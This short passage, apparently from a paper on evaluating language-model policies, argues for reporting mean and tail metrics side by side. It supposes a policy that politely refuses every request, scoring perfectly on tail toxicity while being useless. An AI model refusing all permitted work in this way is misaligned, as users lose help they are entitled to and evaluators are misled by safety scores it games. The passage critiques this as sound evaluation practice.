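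A study should report the mean and the tail for the same policies, along with the reference policy's figures. If a policy met every request with the same polite refusal, only its average helpfulness would show that it was useless. It would have no spread between runs or between answers, and a toxicity classifier would give excellent scores to even its worst 5% of answers.
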